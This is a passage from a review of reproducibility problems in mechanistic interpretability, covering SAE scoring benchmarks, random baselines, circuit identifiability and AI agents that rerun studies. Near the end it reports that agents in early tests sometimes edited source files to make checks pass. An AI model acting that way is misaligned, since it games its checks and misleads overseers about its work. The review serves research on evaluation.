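A researcher who wants to study the most interpretable latents might take the ten with the highest scores. In Pythia, the top tens from two samples of passages shared roughly one latent for detection, two for fuzzing, and fewer than one for simulation and purity. After rewording, by contrast, the top tens for detection shared about nine. Two random sets of ten from about 240 latents would share 0.4 on average.

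The average detection score hardly moved between samples, so it gave no warning that the top ten had changed. The averages for simulation were much less steady:

| Sample | Simulation, Pythia | Simulation, Apertus | Detection, Pythia | Detection, Apertus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
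| 5 | −0.12 | −0.13 | 0.62 | 0.60 |

The simulation averages follow almost the same pattern in both models, although the models have different latents. If each latent's passages were an independent random sample, an average over more than 150 latents should move by only a few hundredths. Something shared by all latents in a sample, such as the order of the evaluation texts, probably affects the score. Part of the instability would then come from this particular implementation. But a shift that raises or lowers every latent's score equally doesn't change the ranking, so it can't explain the changing top tens.

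For detection, coarse scoring may contribute. Each latent typically has ten passages that activate it and ten that don't, and the scorer answers yes or no for each passage. The AUROC can then only take values in steps of 0.05, which leaves many latents tied for a place in the top ten.

### Pipeline choices against SAE architecture

Researchers often use these scores to argue that a new kind of SAE is better than an old one. Van der Ben and colleagues therefore also compared three SAE architectures (ReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka) and estimated how much of the variation in scores came from each choice. For simulation on Pythia, the sample of passages accounted for 50% of the variation, the corpus for 38% and the architecture for 2%. Architecture mattered most for detection on Apertus, where it accounted for 15% and the corpus for 46%. For every score on both models, the four pipeline choices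 together accounted for more of the variation than architecture did.

These shares are approximate, because the paper's main text gives slightly different figures from its appendix and the researchers did not run every combination of choices. The shares also depend on which options the researchers included. One of these was source code, which is very different from the web text that the SAEs were trained on. Architecture had little effect in absolute terms. On Pythia, the ReLU SAE had a higher average simulation score than the Matryoshka SAE (0.76 against 0.60), but on Apertus the Matryoshka SAE scored higher (0.68 against 0.64). Changing the sample moved the average by up to 0.65, so a study with one sample could not attribute a gap of 0.16 to the architecture.

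### The SAEBench audit

SAEBench, a widely used collection of tests for SAEs, includes a version of automatic interpretability and tests that train probes or ablate latents. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited six of its tests. It checked whether a score stays the same when the evaluation runs again, whether it improves as an SAE trains, whether it distinguishes between different SAEs, and whether it agrees with the ground truth on artificial data.

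To measure the noise, he ran each test five times on one Gemma Scope SAE with about 65,000 latents, changing only the evaluation's random seed. If s is the standard deviation of the five scores, the smallest difference between two SAEs that a single run of each can establish with 95% confidence is:

Δ = 2.78 · √2 · s ≈ 3.93 s

The factor of √2 accounts for the noise in both scores, and 2.78 is the cut-off of the t-distribution for a standard deviation estimated from five runs.

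| Test | Mean score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Automatic interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| Spurious Correlation Removal, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| Targeted Probe Perturbation, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

If Gerasimov and colleagues used these tests, their gain of 0.032 for automatic explanations from pooling latents is larger than the noise of single runs, but their gain of 0.017 for detecting concepts with one latent is not. These thresholds are rough because the noise differed by up to a factor of two between the four SAEs that Chanin checked.

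Automatic interpretability scores look far more stable here than in the study by van der Ben and colleagues, mainly because SAEBench averages the scores of 1,000 latents. If the scores of single latents have a standard deviation of 0.12, their average has a standard error of 0.12/√1,000, or about 0.004, which matches the noise in the table. SAEBench also keeps the explainer and corpus the same when it repeats the evaluation with a new seed. The SAEBench figure is therefore good evidence that an SAE's average score is repeatable under one fixed procedure, but not that a given latent's score is.

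### Two tests that fail

The audit rejects two of the tests in the table. Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) trains a probe for each of several classes, such as professions. It then ablates the N latents that matter most to one probe and measures how much more that probe's accuracy falls than the others'. In a good SAE, ablating the latents for "nurse" should lower the nurse probe's accuracy and leave the others' unchanged.

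Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) starts with a probe trained on biased data, such as data in which every doctor is a man. It ablates the N latents most closely tied to gender and measures how much of the probe's bias disappears.

Chanin trained four SAEs on Gemma 2 2B for 1.5 billion tokens and tested them during training. With N = 50 or more, TPP scores fell during training for all four SAEs. SCR scores fell for two of the four even at N = 10, the standard setting. Ranking SAEs by these scores would favour those with less training.

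To compare the scores with true quality, he trained 35 SAEs on artificial activations built from 16,384 known features. He measured each SAE's true quality by matching its decoder vectors to the known features and averaging the cosine similarities. At N = 10, TPP had essentially no rank correlation with true quality (−0.03). SCR had a correlation of 0.65 at N = 10 but −0.64 at N = 500. Even at N = 10, SCR ranked a perfect dictionary, made from the true features, below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. On variants of the artificial data, SCR's correlation at N = 10 ranged from 0.90 to −0.10.

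### What the best test can and can't separate

Chanin found sae-probes to be the most reliable test. Like the older sparse probing test, it trains probes on a few latents, but it uses 113 datasets instead of 5 and chooses the strength of the probe's penalty by cross-validation. The artificial version of sparse probing tracked true quality reasonably well, with correlations from 0.55 to 0.82 on tasks that combined features inside and outside the SAE's dictionary. However, it saturated on tasks with one feature, where nearly every SAE scored above 0.99 with 16 latents, although their true quality ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

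Small differences between SAEs remained hard to detect. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE that differed in one setting, with three training seeds each. Only seven of 34 scores clearly distinguished the variants despite the noise: four measures of reconstruction, sae-probes with one and with five latents, and one score from RAVEL. RAVEL tests whether a researcher can use latents to change one attribute of an entity, such as a city's country, without changing its other attributes. For several of the remaining scores, a different variant scored best with each training seed.

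When Chanin compared SAEs with very different designs, the rankings from different scores agreed moderately, with an average correlation of 0.44, but the average was 0.08 for the Matryoshka variants. The improvements researchers claim for new architectures are usually closer in size to the differences between these variants. The evidence from training runs comes from a single language model, so other models might give clearer results.

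### High scores for random networks

A repeatable score might still not measure what a model has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* by training SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of these models with random weights. One version was the model before any training. In others, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance, either everywhere or everywhere except in the embeddings.

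They sampled 100 latents from each SAE, had Llama 3.1 70B describe them, and scored the descriptions mainly by fuzzing. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped. The gap was wider in smaller models, which agrees with an earlier result by Bricken and colleagues, whose scores clearly separated trained one-layer transformers from random ones. In a control where every token received a new random vector each time it appeared, the latents scored close to chance, so fuzzing does not give high scores to everything.

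Random networks may do well because they still turn the same word into similar activations each time, so an SAE can learn a latent for that word, and a scorer can easily predict where it activates. Heap and colleagues checked this by measuring how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. Latents from random networks mostly responded to one or a few tokens. In trained networks, the spread increased in later layers, as expected if later layers represent more abstract concepts. Automatic interpretability therefore measures how easy a latent is to describe, and a latent that responds to a single word is very easy to describe. Comparing SAEs across training seeds can detect this problem, as Gerasimov and colleagues found with their random GPT-2.

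### SAEs with random parts

Another control keeps the trained language model and randomizes the SAE. Chanin shuffled the decoder vectors of a Gemma Scope SAE, so that each latent still activated on the same text but added the wrong direction to the reconstruction. He also built an SAE with random weights and the same L0.

| Test | Original SAE | Shuffled decoder | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
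| Automatic interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| RAVEL (changing one attribute) | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |

Automatic interpretability and sae-probes use only the latents' activations, so they can't detect a broken decoder. One of the two is the test that Chanin found most reliable. Neither score gives useful evidence to a researcher who wants to steer a model by adding a latent's decoder vector. Random weights lower both scores, but a score of 0.745 could look respectable to a reader who didn't know the random baseline.

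Korznikov and colleagues (2026) reported an even smaller gap. According to *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (Noël, 2026), they found that baselines with frozen random features matched fully trained SAEs on reconstruction, interpretability, sparse probing and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72 for editing). The choice of baseline may explain the difference from Chanin's result. A baseline with some parts frozen can still train the rest, whereas Chanin tuned only a threshold in his random SAE, to match the L0. In either case, a score is easier to interpret next to the score of a random SAE.

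### The token where the effect is measured

Ablating a latent and measuring the change in the model's output requires no description of the latent. But a latent can be active on hundreds of tokens, so researchers have to choose where to measure. They usually choose the token where the latent activates most strongly. Noël points out that this token depends on the SAE being tested.

Suppose two SAEs have nearly the same latent. In SAE A it activates at 8.0 on "bank" and 7.9 on "river", and in SAE B at 7.8 and 8.1. The usual rule is to measure a latent's effect at the token where it activates most, which is "bank" for A and "river" for B. If ablating the latent changes the output by 0.5 at "bank" and 0.1 at "river" in both SAEs, the study will report a fivefold difference between two latents that behave almost identically.

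Noël matched latents between six of Google's released SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. For each pair of SAEs, the matched latents had the same strongest token only 30% to 48% of the time. Even for latents with nearly identical decoder vectors, the figure was 60%.

To measure the consequences, he trained six TopK SAEs from the same starting weights, so that a latent with a given number started as the same direction in all six. He changed one training choice in each, such as the learning rate or the order of the text. He then ablated each latent and measured how far the model's next-token probabilities moved. When he measured each latent at the tokens where it was strongest in that SAE, 7.6% of the variation in effects came from the same latent having different effects in different SAEs. When he measured all six SAEs at the same tokens, this share was indistinguishable from zero. On Gemma 3 1B, it fell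 from 11.9% to 2.4%, or to 6.3% when he chose the shared tokens another way.

More text made the problem worse because each latent had more candidate tokens. On Gemma 2 2B, the strongest token matched between two SAEs for 18.1% of latents with 96 text sequences and 10.0% with 1,536. The token accounted for 67.4% of the variation in effects, more than the latent and the SAE combined. Measuring a latent's effect at a single token therefore reveals little about its typical effect.

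The study is a preprint by a single author, and its six SAEs were each trained on only 12 million tokens. The shared-token comparison covers only the 55% (Gemma 2) or 35% (Gemma 3) of evaluated latents that were active on a common token in all six SAEs. The mismatch between strongest tokens also appeared in Google's SAEs, so it doesn't depend on these small ones.

A score that reads only one fixed position can miss latents completely. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) compared the effect of ablating single latents with the effect implied by a probe that reads only the last token. In 213 of the 548 cases where ablation had a non-negligible effect, the latent was never active on the last token, so the probe implied no effect.

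The size of the intervention also affects the scores. Ablating a strongly active latent changes the activations more than ablating a weakly active one, so researchers can report either the raw effect or the effect per unit of change. Noël compared the most rarely active latents of a trained SAE with equally rare latents in a random dictionary. Ablating the trained latents had 0.68 times the raw effect of ablating the random ones, but 1.69 times the effect per unit of change. Both differences were statistically significant, so the same data could support the claim that rare trained latents matter less than random ones or that they matter more, depending on the score.

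## What the cases share, where they differ and which checks catch them

In all eight cases, a defensible change of method changed what a study would report. More data would remove some of these differences in results but not others, and a few come from mistakes, so the check that helps depends on the cause.

### Four causes of a changed conclusion

When two specifications give different answers, the cause is sampling noise if the difference shrinks as the researcher adds prompts or passages. If the difference persists and the specifications measure different things, the choice of specification changed the question. If they measure the same thing and both answers meet the criteria equally well, the criteria allow several answers. If an answer fails a test with a known solution, or the method doesn't work as described, the cause is an error. A case appears more than once in the table if its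 parts have different causes.

| Cause | Case | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling noise | Automatic scores for latents | A latent's score depends on about ten passages, but an average over 1,000 latents varied by only 0.004 |
| Sampling noise | Prompts in circuit discovery | An edge's exact score varies across prompts by about half its mean, and averaging over more prompts reduces the error |
| Changed question | Width of an SAE | Width sets how finely the SAE divides concepts, and new latents kept appearing from 768 to 12,288 latents |
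| Changed question | Text | An SAE trained on web text needed over 32 latents to match what one latent from chat text captured about refusal |
| Changed question | Corruption in patching | Replacing the first two names instead of the repeated one revealed all three name movers |
| Changed question | Ablation | In a compiled model, one edge was necessary under zero ablation and unnecessary under resampling |
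| Several valid answers | Seed of an SAE | Two runs on the same 8 billion tokens shared only 42% of their latents |
| Several valid answers | Settings of a circuit search | Two circuits with only three edges in common each disagreed with the model on about 20% of prompts |
| Several valid answers | Penalty and training set of a probe | Truth and obedience coincide in most training sets, and one probe that followed obedience had an AUROC of 0.032 for truth |
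| Plain error | L0 set too low | With 11 features active and an L0 of 5, every latent mixed several features |
| Plain error | A score for ranking SAEs | Spurious Correlation Removal ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of 35 trained SAEs |
| Plain error | A test coarser than the claim | Keeping every outgoing connection of a selected component raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 points |

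Some of these cases could be classified differently. The share of unstable SAE latents fell at first as the training data grew, so part of the seed effect is noise, but the share then levelled off at about 8%. Noisy estimates may also cause some of the instability of circuits. A low L0 is an error only if a correct L0 exists, and the evidence for that is stronger on artificial data than on language models. Choosing between probability and logit difference in patching changes the question, but using probability when it is already near its ceiling is closer to an error.

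### Many explanations of one small network

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data would determine its value uniquely. In the model y = a·b·x, for example, data can establish that a·b is 6 but not whether a and b are 2 and 3 or 1 and 6. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux et al. asked whether the explanations in mechanistic interpretability are identifiable. They counted two explanations as incompatible if both met the same criteria for the same behaviour but described different algorithms, or placed the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

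They trained a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output. It computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one input is 1. Several algorithms can do this, for example:

(a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b)

(a AND NOT b) OR (b AND NOT a)

The two formulas always give the same output, but their intermediate steps can differ. If both inputs are 1, both bracketed steps equal 1 in the first formula and 0 in the second. A mechanistic explanation should establish which steps the network carries out, and where.

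The team tried the two strategies that researchers use. One begins with a circuit and then interprets its neurons. The team ran every possible sub-network as if it were a complete network, and 85 of them computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for logic gates that matched each neuron's activations. Many neurons match more than one gate. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when only one input is 1, and 2 when both are. The neuron is an OR gate if "on" means above 0.5, but an AND gate if "on" means above 1.5. The perfect circuits had an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

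The other strategy begins with an algorithm and searches for neurons that hold its intermediate values, as DAS does. A placement of these values in neurons passes if changing a value inside the algorithm and making the corresponding change in the network always give the same output. The team tested only two algorithms and found perfect placements for both, 159 in total. Together, the two strategies produced 45,702 explanations of one tiny network, most of them incompatible with one another.

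When the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons each, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first strategy. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one algorithm placement. The medians leave out networks for which the team found no valid explanation. The circuit-first counts are also too low because the team searched only circuits that excluded more than 30% of the network.

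Training one network on several logic gates at once had the opposite effect. The number of explanations fell as more gates were added, up to four, and then did not change significantly. A language model has far more neurons than these networks but also learns far more tasks, so it is unclear from these experiments whether its behaviours would have more or fewer rival explanations.

The team also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers, so the ambiguity persists with real images. But the part they searched was about as small as the XOR network, which makes this only weak evidence about larger models.

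### Whether an explanation has to be unique

One reply is that a useful explanation need not be the only one. An engineer who wants to predict or control a model can accept any explanation that lets them do so reliably. Wu and colleagues defended DAS this way against the charge that its directions are illusory, noting that the directions still predicted and changed the model's behaviour. Physicists also use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which posit different underlying quantities but make identical predictions.

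This reply is convincing when someone can test the explanation on its intended task. It is weaker when someone uses an explanation to rule something out. A researcher who wants to show that a model has no mechanism for deception can't rely on one valid circuit if thousands of other valid circuits would put the computation elsewhere in the model.

Researchers who want a unique explanation need stricter criteria. Preferring the simplest circuit wasn't enough in the XOR experiments, and it would be odd to reject a completely different explanation because it has one more neuron. The team suggests requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out, an idea from the theory of causal abstraction, and testing each explanation against several criteria at once. Some of the 45,543 circuit interpretations would probably fail such tests, because the circuit-first search never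 intervened on the full network, but the 159 algorithm placements had already passed an intervention test. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) also cites recent theoretical work which implies that causal abstraction can itself become too permissive to be informative.

### Why flips go unnoticed

Most papers report a single run. According to Méloux and colleagues, circuit discovery produces point estimates, meaning single results from one finite dataset and one group of settings, and researchers seldom report how uncertain these estimates are. One run returns a list of edges but doesn't show whether another sample of prompts would return the same list.

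Shared defaults make the problem harder to see. Two groups that use the same library with its default settings will tend to get the same answer, and their agreement looks like a replication. Méloux and colleagues themselves used a library's defaults for every setting they weren't testing. Mahale took the options for the multiverse analysis from a single library, which doesn't offer optimal ablation. Mahale also didn't fix the software error in one scoring method, because the study tested the library as published. Researchers can inherit a seed too, as with the Gemma Scope SAEs that all started from the same seed.

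An average can also stay steady when the individual scores behind it change. On Pythia-160M, van der Ben and colleagues found that the mean detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four corpora, while the scores of individual latents had an ICC of only 0.15. Papers tend to report the average, but anyone steering a model or studying a circuit has to pick individual latents.

A wrong description can sound as plausible as a right one. Van der Ben and colleagues found that descriptions of a latent stayed very similar across conditions even when the scores changed a great deal. In the older study of BERT, annotators found a clear pattern in 82% of random directions. In Mahale's results, 47.9% of the claims placed the IOI behaviour mostly in the early layers and 43.6% mostly in the late layers, and either claim would look reasonable in a paper.

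### Seeds that set weights and seeds that pick prompts

The seed strongly affects which latents an SAE learns but hardly affects the claims in Mahale's study, because it controls different things in the two cases. In SAE training, it sets the starting weights, which influence which of many similarly good dictionaries the SAE learns.

Mahale's searches don't train anything, so the seed only picks the prompts over which the search averages its scores. Two samples of similar prompts give similar averages. Fixing this seed lowered the flip rate by 0.0009, compared with 0.1377 for fixing the metric. Mahale therefore cautions against reading the result as evidence about randomness in general.

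A seed that only picks a sample can still change the results if the sample is small. In automatic scoring, the seed picks ten passages per latent, and the choice of passages accounted for at least half of the variation in simulation scores on Pythia. A paper that reports stable results across five seeds should state what the seeds controlled.

### Checks, costs and blind spots

| Check | What it can reveal | Cost |
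|---|---|---|
| Retraining SAEs with several seeds | Several valid answers | One full training run per seed |
| Bootstrap resampling of prompts | Sampling noise | 100 or more repeated searches |
| Sweeps over settings | Changed questions and several valid answers | One run per setting, or thousands for a full grid |
| Random controls | Plain error | Little, since the control needs no training |
| Stability check for automatic scores | Sampling noise | A few more rounds of scoring |
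| Pre-registration | Choices made after seeing the results | Planning time |
| Filing protocol | How far a written claim depends on the method | A full grid |
| Rerunning the code | Plain error and undisclosed choices | About 2 hours for a person, less for an AI agent |

**Retraining.** Song and colleagues want researchers to measure agreement between seeds routinely. The agreement of about 0.80 that they reached with TopK SAEs is not a pass mark. When latents reappear across seeds, researchers can reuse their labels. Agreement matters even more for SAEs trained on private data, because outsiders can't check the latents against the text. However, every seed optimizes the same loss, so several runs can agree on the wrong latents. SAEs with too low an L0 moved away from the correct features even when they started from them.

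**Bootstrap resampling.** Méloux and colleagues suggest calling a circuit stable if the mean Jaccard index exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 resamples of the prompts. They stress that this threshold is tentative. It is strict for large circuits, since two circuits of 100 edges each would have to share 89 edges to pass. In their own bootstrap test, the average over all models and tasks was 0.56. Tiny circuits can pass more easily, as the one-edge circuit for subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small did.

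Repeating an exact search 100 times on GPT-2 small would take billions of model runs. Methods that score each prompt separately need much less compute, because a researcher could store the scores and resample them without running the model again. Bootstrapping can't detect an error that affects every resample equally, such as a badly chosen corruption. The Jaccard index treats all edges alike, so a circuit with a stable core can fail the check if its peripheral edges change.

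**Sweeps.** Changing one choice at a time from a default setup requires few runs. For Mahale's seven choices, which have 32 options in total, it would take 26 specifications instead of the planned 18,480. But it misses the effects of combining choices. When Mahale decomposed the variation in circuit size, the combination of ablation and corruption accounted for 78.8% and the ablation alone for only 4.4%.

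Which methodological choice to standardize depends on the outcome of interest. In the same analysis, the metric accounted for 0.7% of the variation in circuit size but had the largest effect on the written claims. A standards body that looked only at the circuits would standardize the ablation and leave most of the disagreement between claims unresolved.

**Random controls.** Comparing a result with one from a random SAE or circuit can show that a score doesn't measure learning. Automatic interpretability, for example, gave an SAE with random weights a score of 0.694 and the original 0.790. A result that beats a random control can still be unstable. The average overlap between Mahale's circuits was about 45 times what chance would give at their median size, but the claims flipped for 73% of pairs.

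To check stability, Van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the scoring with several random draws of passages, the easiest factor to vary. The ICC across draws should be at least 0.5, and the overlap between the top-ranked latents should be at least twice what chance would give. In their own data, none of the eight combinations of model and score reached that ICC.

The second threshold is lenient. With 240 latents, two top-ten lists that share only one latent would pass, because their Jaccard index is 1/19, or 0.053, against about 0.022 by chance. Van der Ben and colleagues call passing both thresholds a minimum condition, not a guarantee that the scores are valid.

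Their reporting checklist includes the corpus, the passage selection method, the number of draws, the explainer's name and version, and at least one measure of stability. It omits the scorer, which they kept fixed and list as a source of instability they did not study.

**Pre-registration.** Mahale published the plan before running the main grid, drafted one abstract for each possible outcome, and logged every later deviation. Pre-registration prevents a researcher from choosing a specification or threshold because of its result, but different specifications can still give different results. It can also commit a study to a misleading statistic, as it did with one of Mahale's measures.

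### Pooled figures and circuit size

Mahale found that pooling circuits of different sizes distorted three results. To see how this can happen, suppose ten small circuits all support the claim "sparse" and ten large ones all support "distributed". Circuits of the same size never disagree, but 100 of the 190 possible pairs combine a small circuit with a large one, so the pooled flip rate is 53%.

In the actual data, the flip rate fell from 73.2% to 27.5% when Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, and the comparison with random circuits reversed. The third result was that, over all sizes, the written claims differed more often than the circuits' answers did, by 33 percentage points, well above the 10 points that the plan required. Within single sizes, the gap was below 10 points for six of the ten sizes and negative for five of those. The pre-registered test therefore supported a conclusion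 that holds for only some sizes. Results from a sweep or random control also need to be broken down by size whenever its settings produce objects of different sizes.

### The filing protocol

Mahale's protocol is for a company that files an interpretability claim with a regulator. The company would:

1. List the choices and options that a competent analyst could defend, with a citation for each.
2. Publish fixed code that turns a circuit into a claim, without using a language model.
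3. Run the specifications and compute the flip rate and the modal share of the resulting claims.
4. File the claim only if the modal share is at least 1 − α, where α is the tolerated share of disagreement.
5. Report both numbers, the share of specifications that produced no circuit for each option, and the breakdown of any pooled figure.

With α = 0.2, the modal share must be at least 80%. The IOI claims reached 41.1%, and even the vaguest version, which distinguished only two possible statements, reached only 72.9%.

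The protocol is practical because the regulator doesn't have to decide which method is right. But the company decides which options to list, and leaving out options that disagree or making the claim vaguer would raise the modal share. A high share also shows only that the methods agree, and they could all have the same flaw. The protocol would work better if someone other than the company chose the options.

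### Audits by other researchers

Barez and colleagues note recent calls for interpretability claims to be falsifiable and reproducible. Lan and colleagues argue that peer review of single papers can't ensure that claims meet these standards. In their main example, two peer-reviewed papers, from 2023 and 2024, reached contradictory conclusions about how a neural network produces one behaviour. A third paper in 2025 found that each was partly right and that their results weren't comparable because of the methods they used. Until then, readers had no agreed way to decide between the first two.

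One proposal is an online platform where researchers would post replications, negative results and criticism at any time. Much of this material is now scattered across forum posts, chat servers and social media, and checking other people's work earns little credit. The platform would list each user's contributions on their profile. Recurring lessons would become guidelines, such as testing activation patching with several kinds of prompts. Software would also trace each claim to the experiments and assumptions behind it, and warn the claim's followers if one of those assumptions turned out to be false.

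One objection is that standards would be premature and discourage new methods. Lan and colleagues answer that guidelines should be minimal and open to revision, and warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour. A more serious difficulty is that the platform needs active users, and Lan and colleagues had not yet recruited any. Their proposal would help most with changed questions and conflicting papers, which a check on a single study can't reveal.

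### Rerunning studies with AI agents

Some errors appear only when someone runs the code. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) introduces MechEvalAgent, a group of AI agents that rerun interpretability studies using Anthropic's Claude Code. It was tested on 30 research outputs: ten replications and ten open-ended projects by AI agents, and ten code repositories by human researchers. The agents checked whether the conclusions followed from the evidence, whether the results could be reproduced, and whether the findings held for new models or data. The agent that repeated the experiments couldn't see the original report, so it couldn't copy the results.

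More than 90% of the outputs failed at least one reproducibility check. In one replication, the report gave a correlation of 0.66, but the rerun gave 0.72. The original code had used only the first 20 examples, an undisclosed restriction. In a replication of the IOI study, the report stated that the evidence "strongly supports" the hypothesis, although the circuit retained −4.2% of the model's logit difference, so it gave the wrong name a slightly higher logit.

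Human experts used the same checklists and found 87 problems. MechEvalAgent found 67 of these and 51 others, and agreed with the experts on over 80% of judgements. Versions that couldn't run the code agreed with the experts only about 45% of the time. The experts needed 2.2 hours per output on average, while the agents usually took less than 30 minutes for agent-written projects and about an hour for human-written ones.

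These figures probably overstate the system's performance somewhat. The three experts co-wrote the study, and each output was judged by only one of them. An output also failed a check if it failed in any of three automated runs, which raises the number of problems found. In early tests, the agents sometimes edited the source files to justify a pass, so Bai and colleagues restricted the agents' access.

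Rerunning code with its original settings reproduces a result even when another defensible specification would reverse it. The tests on new models and data can expose some of these cases, but the experts thought some of the tests were too shallow. For example, the agents sometimes checked only whether the early layers of another model played a similar role.
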